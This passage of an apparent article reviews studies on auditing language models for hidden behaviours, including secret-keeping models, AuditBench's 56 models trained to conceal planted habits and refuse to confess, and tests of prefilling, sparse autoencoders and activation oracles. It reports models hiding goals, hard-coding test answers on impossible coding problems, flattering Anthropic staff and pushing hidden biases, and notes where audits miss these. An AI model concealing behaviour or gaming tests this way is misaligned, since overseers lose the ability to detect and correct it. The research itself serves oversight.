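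The results were different when the researchers asked for the secret directly. The best method was prefilling, in which the experimenter writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", so that the most natural continuation is the secret. Prefilling and a related method, which makes the model write the user's next message, succeeded more than 90% of the time for the coded instruction and the user's gender. The white-box tools also improved on reading the reply alone, but by less than these two methods did.

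Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret. The activations may then contain little trace of the secret for a tool to detect. This limits what investigators can learn from activations on any one prompt, but they can partly avoid the problem by choosing prompts that require the model to use the secret.

Prefilling worked much less well for the secret word, apparently because training had strongly suppressed that English word. Asking for the word in another language helped.

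These secrets were fairly simple, and the investigator saw only one reply. A person who could hold a long conversation might have uncovered them without any special tool. Researchers call prefilling a reply and making the model write the user's next message "black-box" methods because they involve only text, but most chat apps don't let users do either.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

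The largest comparison so far is *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026). They trained 14 hidden behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Some were obvious, such as constant flattery, while others appeared only in certain contexts, such as a preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions.

The researchers made four versions of the model for each of the 14 behaviours, giving 56 models in total. They taught the behaviour either with conversations that demonstrated it or with invented documents that described it. They then trained the model not to confess, using one of two methods. The milder one showed the model examples of good concealment, and the stronger one also penalised confessions.

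The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it submitted ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the hidden behaviour. Each configuration had 896 runs, 16 on each target model.

Ordinary chat succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which succeeded 58.0% of the time, used text completion, which gives the model raw text to continue without marking it as part of a conversation. A second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time, and the tool ran them all and returned the results. Similar tools for writing the user's messages and for prefilling succeeded 53.2% and 51.6% of the time. Without the second model, these three methods did no better than ordinary chat.

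The white-box tools were sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model writes. Whether they helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

| How the target learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Average effect of white-box tools |
|---|---|---:|
| Documents | Milder | 40.2% → 46.9% |
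| Conversations | Milder | Little change, at about 34% |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points worse than chat |
| Conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points worse than chat |

These averages combine tools that performed very differently. Activation oracles were among the best, while steering the model towards honesty reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%. A test of white-box access therefore evaluates only the particular tools used, and better ones might produce a different result.

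The advantage of the best prompting tools also depended on how the models were trained. With document-trained models, assisted text completion succeeded more than 80% of the time, probably because continuing a document resembles their training. With models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession, no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which of the four versions is most like a commercial model with an undesirable habit, so the 58% figure is a poor guide to how well prompting would work on such a model.

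Text completion was also unavailable to outsiders when they tried to explain GPT-4o's weakness at chess. They can use it on open-weight models, but for most commercial chatbots it is fairer to compare internal tools with ordinary chat.

### When a tool made the difference

One behaviour was a tendency to criticise proposals to regulate AI. In the document-trained version with the milder concealment training, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using ordinary chat and in 8 using a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder listed active features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which gave the agent a topic to ask about. The agent then questioned the model about particular policies until the bias became clear.

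Here the internal tool suggested where to look, and prompting confirmed the behaviour. But other tools did better on the same model. With an activation oracle, 14 of 16 runs succeeded, and with either assisted prefilling or text completion, 15 did.

None of the white-box tools helped the agent find another behaviour, in which the model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. When a different tool made the model write the user's messages, the model wrote as users who claimed to work there. The agent then made that claim itself and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained one.

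Even automated prompting can narrow a search. Petri, a program that runs many test conversations, helped the agent find a model's habit of deferring to users who were wrong. The agent succeeded in 41 of 64 runs with Petri, compared with 17 with ordinary chat. But it found a model's concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs with Petri, compared with 60 with ordinary chat. Petri's default conversations focus on situations such as opportunities for sabotage, and the agent relied on them too much.

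### Why good evidence often didn't help

Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools could produce evidence of the hidden behaviour without improving the agent's success rate. They call this the tool-to-agent gap. It makes the white-box results harder to interpret, because a low score may reflect either a poor tool or an agent that used it badly.

Agents never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it was available without assistance. Agents with prefilling often started the reply with words the model would probably have produced anyway. The assisted versions of these tools avoided both problems by automatically generating a wide range of inputs. This extra help may therefore account for part of prompting's lead over internal tools.

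Misleading evidence was another problem. A model steered towards honesty often admitted to faults it didn't have, and the agent then spent its limited time investigating them. A human investigator might make the same mistake, since it is hard to ignore a confession.

Agents also failed to turn relevant evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that simply returned the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a good clue, but the agents asked general questions about coding and puzzles instead of giving the model a problem it couldn't solve. Agents misread evidence from prompts too. When summaries of one model's conversations described it becoming steadily more enthusiastic, agents mistook this for sycophancy.

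Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. An agent more capable than Haiku 4.5 might make better use of every tool, and the ranking might change.

### Planted behaviours may be too easy to read

Deliberately training a behaviour into a model may leave traces that a naturally acquired behaviour wouldn't. In an earlier draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of their three kinds of secret-keeping model without mixing in unrelated conversations. The models' activations became biased towards their secrets, which made the white-box tools unrealistically effective at finding the secret word. For the final version, the researchers added ten unrelated examples for every example about the secret.

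In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method affects how well the tools work. They gave small open-weight models one of three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines in military discussions or favouring Italian food. They used seven training methods for each habit and adjusted the training so that the models showed the habit about equally often. If the tools detected only the strength of the habit, they should have worked about equally well on all seven.

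Results varied widely with the training method, the habit being taught, the underlying model and even how the researchers generated the training examples. Activation oracles usually worked poorly on models that acquired the habit during a normal stage of training instead of in a separate stage afterwards. Learning a habit during normal training is probably closer to how commercial models acquire odd habits, so a tool that succeeds in an auditing game may work less well on commercial models.

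The researchers also trained new models on the replies of models that already had a habit. Activation oracles identified the habit 16.3% of the time in these new models, compared with 41.1% in the models trained directly. This may be because the original training examples had an unnatural style that left a distinctive trace, which a model trained only on another model's normal replies wouldn't have.

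Mixing in unrelated data, as Cywiński and colleagues did, wasn't a reliable fix. Across eight comparisons with activation oracles, it made the habit clearly harder to identify in two and clearly easier in two, and it made little difference in the other four.

Internal tools did have one advantage in this study. An investigator that read the models' replies to prompts unrelated to the habit could rarely guess it, but activation oracles sometimes identified it from the activations on such prompts. This would help an outsider who hasn't thought of asking about submarines. But the best results generally required a comparison with the model from before the habit was added. Commercial models often have no natural equivalent of that earlier model, and the public couldn't access one anyway. The models in the study also had only about a billion weights each, so the results may not apply to larger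 ones.

In a later test on Sheshadri and colleagues' models, results again depended on how the models were trained. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* introduces a white-box method that isolates the main change between a model's weights before and after training. The method greatly improved results on models trained on documents but barely helped with those trained on conversations. A black-box method that compared the token probabilities of two models did about as well.

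### Behaviours nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues avoided the problem of planted behaviours by testing internal tools on the odd responses that CHIVE had found in ordinary conversations. A predictor agent read a conversation and estimated the probability that a given prompt edit would change how often a behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points.

CHIVE had already run the edits, so the researchers knew which claims were true (a change of at least 50 points) and which were false (at most 15). The false claims were plausible, since each came from an edit the investigator agent had chosen to try. For example, the predictor might have to judge whether renaming max and min would change Gemma's description of randomNum.

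Some predictors saw only the conversation. Others could also make up to five calls to one of three tools that read the target model's activations: an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, or a natural-language autoencoder, which is a model trained to describe an activation in ordinary words.

The researchers measured how often a predictor would give a true claim a higher probability than a false one, where guessing would score 50%. For claims about Gemma-3-27B, the scores were:

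| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Conversation only | 81.4% | 81.9% | 79.3% |
| With activation oracle | 81.0% | 81.0% | 78.4% |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 80.8% | 81.2% | 65.4% |
| With sparse autoencoder | 81.2% | 80.9% | 74.6% |

None of the tools improved any model's predictions, and two made Gemini's much worse. The researchers also found no improvement on Qwen3-8B or when they allowed more tool calls. They had Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

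The tools did affect the predictors' estimates. In one case from an earlier run, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The predictor had to estimate the probability that Gemma would change its recommendation if the user said the chatbot must reply in natural language. From the conversation alone, the predictor estimated 50%. It lowered this to 25% after the natural-language autoencoder's output showed no sign that Gemma distinguished models that can write text from those that can't. Gemma did not change its recommendation.

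In another case, the autoencoder's descriptions misled the predictor. A user asked what kinds of goals streamers on Twitch set, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and Gemma had copied it. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the descriptions mentioned examples of famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that changing the default wouldn't matter. In fact, changing it eliminated the behaviour. Without the descriptions, the predictor had identified where the name came from and leaned towards the right answer.

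Such gains and losses roughly cancelled out. With the natural-language autoencoder, predictors tended to answer that an edit would have no effect. This raised their accuracy on false claims from 74% to 81% but lowered it on true claims from 73% to 63%.

The descriptions also rarely stated what caused what. A judge model checked 479 true claims and found that the descriptions explicitly stated the cause for only three. They often contained weaker clues, but these added almost nothing to what the predictor could learn by reading the conversation.

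This helps to explain why the same kinds of tools can succeed in auditing games. A planted secret may show up as a concept with no obvious connection to the prompt, such as gold when nobody has mentioned it, which makes it stand out. With natural behaviours, the cause is usually something in the prompt, such as a parameter name. The investigator can already see the name, so they learn little from finding that the model has represented it, and still need to find out whether it caused the error.

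### What CHIVE's test leaves out

The test compares predictors who only read a conversation with predictors who also use an internal tool. It doesn't directly compare those tools with prompting, because the predictors couldn't run any prompts. Someone who could run prompts would make the edit and count the results.

Karvonen and colleagues also barred the predictors from changing activations, since doing so could come close to running the edit itself. The rule is reasonable for a prediction test, but it excludes patching and steering. These methods can show that an answer depends on a feature, as swapping Texas for California did.

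The test included only behaviours that CHIVE could explain with prompt edits. The internal tools gave no improvement even without the filters for vague or confounded cases, but the choice of behaviours matters more than the filters. If a behaviour occurs because a model recognises, without saying so, that it is being tested, simple edits may not reveal the cause, and an internal tool could be much more useful.

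Karvonen and colleagues call their test a proxy for such cases. They argue that researchers most need interpretability tools when they cannot check the answer any other way, which also makes it impossible to measure whether the tools are right. Testing the tools on questions with known answers is the best available substitute, and failure there is a bad sign for harder questions.

The argument is persuasive if both kinds of question depend on similar information. Some probably do, since many CHIVE cases depend on how a model interprets an ambiguous sentence. But a tool that can't predict the effect of renaming a parameter might still detect that a model is treating a conversation as a test. The result should reduce confidence in these three tools for explaining particular responses. It is weaker evidence about other uses, or about methods that trace connections through the model's weights.

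### Finding a hypothesis or testing one

Defenders of internal tools can reply that prediction is the wrong test. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest using their tool mainly to generate hypotheses, because its descriptions aren't reliable enough to trust without checking. A tool could often be wrong and still be valuable if it suggested causes nobody would otherwise have considered.

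Karvonen and colleagues examined four examples from that paper. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian, and the tool pointed to training data in which developers had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. In another, a model ignored a calculator's wrong result because it had already worked out the answer itself. In the third, a model planned ahead for a rhyme. In the fourth, a model kept giving a wrong answer because it had memorised it, even though its own reasoning had reached the right one.

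Karvonen and colleagues described each behaviour, but not its cause, to Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 and asked each model for its top five hypotheses, ten times. For every example, both models included the right cause in their first three guesses in at least six of the ten attempts. The researchers conclude that the harder task is often identifying which hypothesis is correct. They expect that a leading model could usually get approximately the right cause within 10 to 100 guesses.

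This is a useful challenge, but four examples can't settle the question. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, so they may have unintentionally included helpful details. One of the causes may also have been in the models' training data. Karvonen and colleagues chose models trained before the autoencoder paper appeared, but Lindsey and colleagues published their finding about planned rhymes in March 2025, and Opus 4.5 came out that November. Opus 4.5's first guess was planning in seven of ten attempts, compared with two for the older Opus 4.1.

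A list of guesses also takes work to check. Testing five hypotheses with one edit each and 30 runs per edit requires 150 runs, plus runs of the original prompt. Testing 100 would require 3,000. A tool that moved the right hypothesis from 80th place to second would save a lot of effort, even if a language model could eventually have suggested it. Some hypotheses can't be tested with prompts. Anyone might guess that faulty translations made a model answer in Russian, but confirming it requires the training data.

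Investigators also have less need for internal tools to find a behaviour they have already seen, for example in a puzzling screenshot. CHIVE's investigator is in this position. Sheshadri and colleagues' agents, however, had to discover that a model was biased against AI regulation before they could study the bias, and a list of internal features gave them a topic to try. Karvonen and colleagues accept that internal tools can be useful for this kind of search and for scanning many conversations for anything unusual.

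### People and crowds

Most of the investigators in these comparisons were automated agents, not people. The games with human investigators, by Marks and colleagues and in the UK, involved a few small teams of researchers. Agents are imperfect substitutes for people. Anthropic found that its agents sometimes lost track of long investigations in ways a person wouldn't. A person might also recognise a clue that Haiku missed, or lose interest long before the 896th run.

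Agents also can't show what a crowd of people would achieve. Pooling their findings helped Anthropic's agents even though they were copies of one another. A crowd should have more varied ideas, provided its members don't all copy the same prompt. But they would have to share their failures and agree on what the evidence showed, which Anthropic's system did automatically.

No published test appears to compare a human crowd with internal tools. The closest work addresses a different question. For example, *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) studies which cases of bias in AI agents' decisions crowdworkers consider most important, and how they interpret those cases.

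A fair test would randomly assign people to use either prompts alone or prompts and internal tools. Some would work alone and others would pool their results, with the same total time for each group. The organisers should include both natural and planted behaviours, and score each explanation by how well it predicts the results of new prompts. They should also include some behaviours that no prompt edit has explained, and check explanations of these by changing the model's activations. Open-weight models and a site like Neuronpedia would make this practical.
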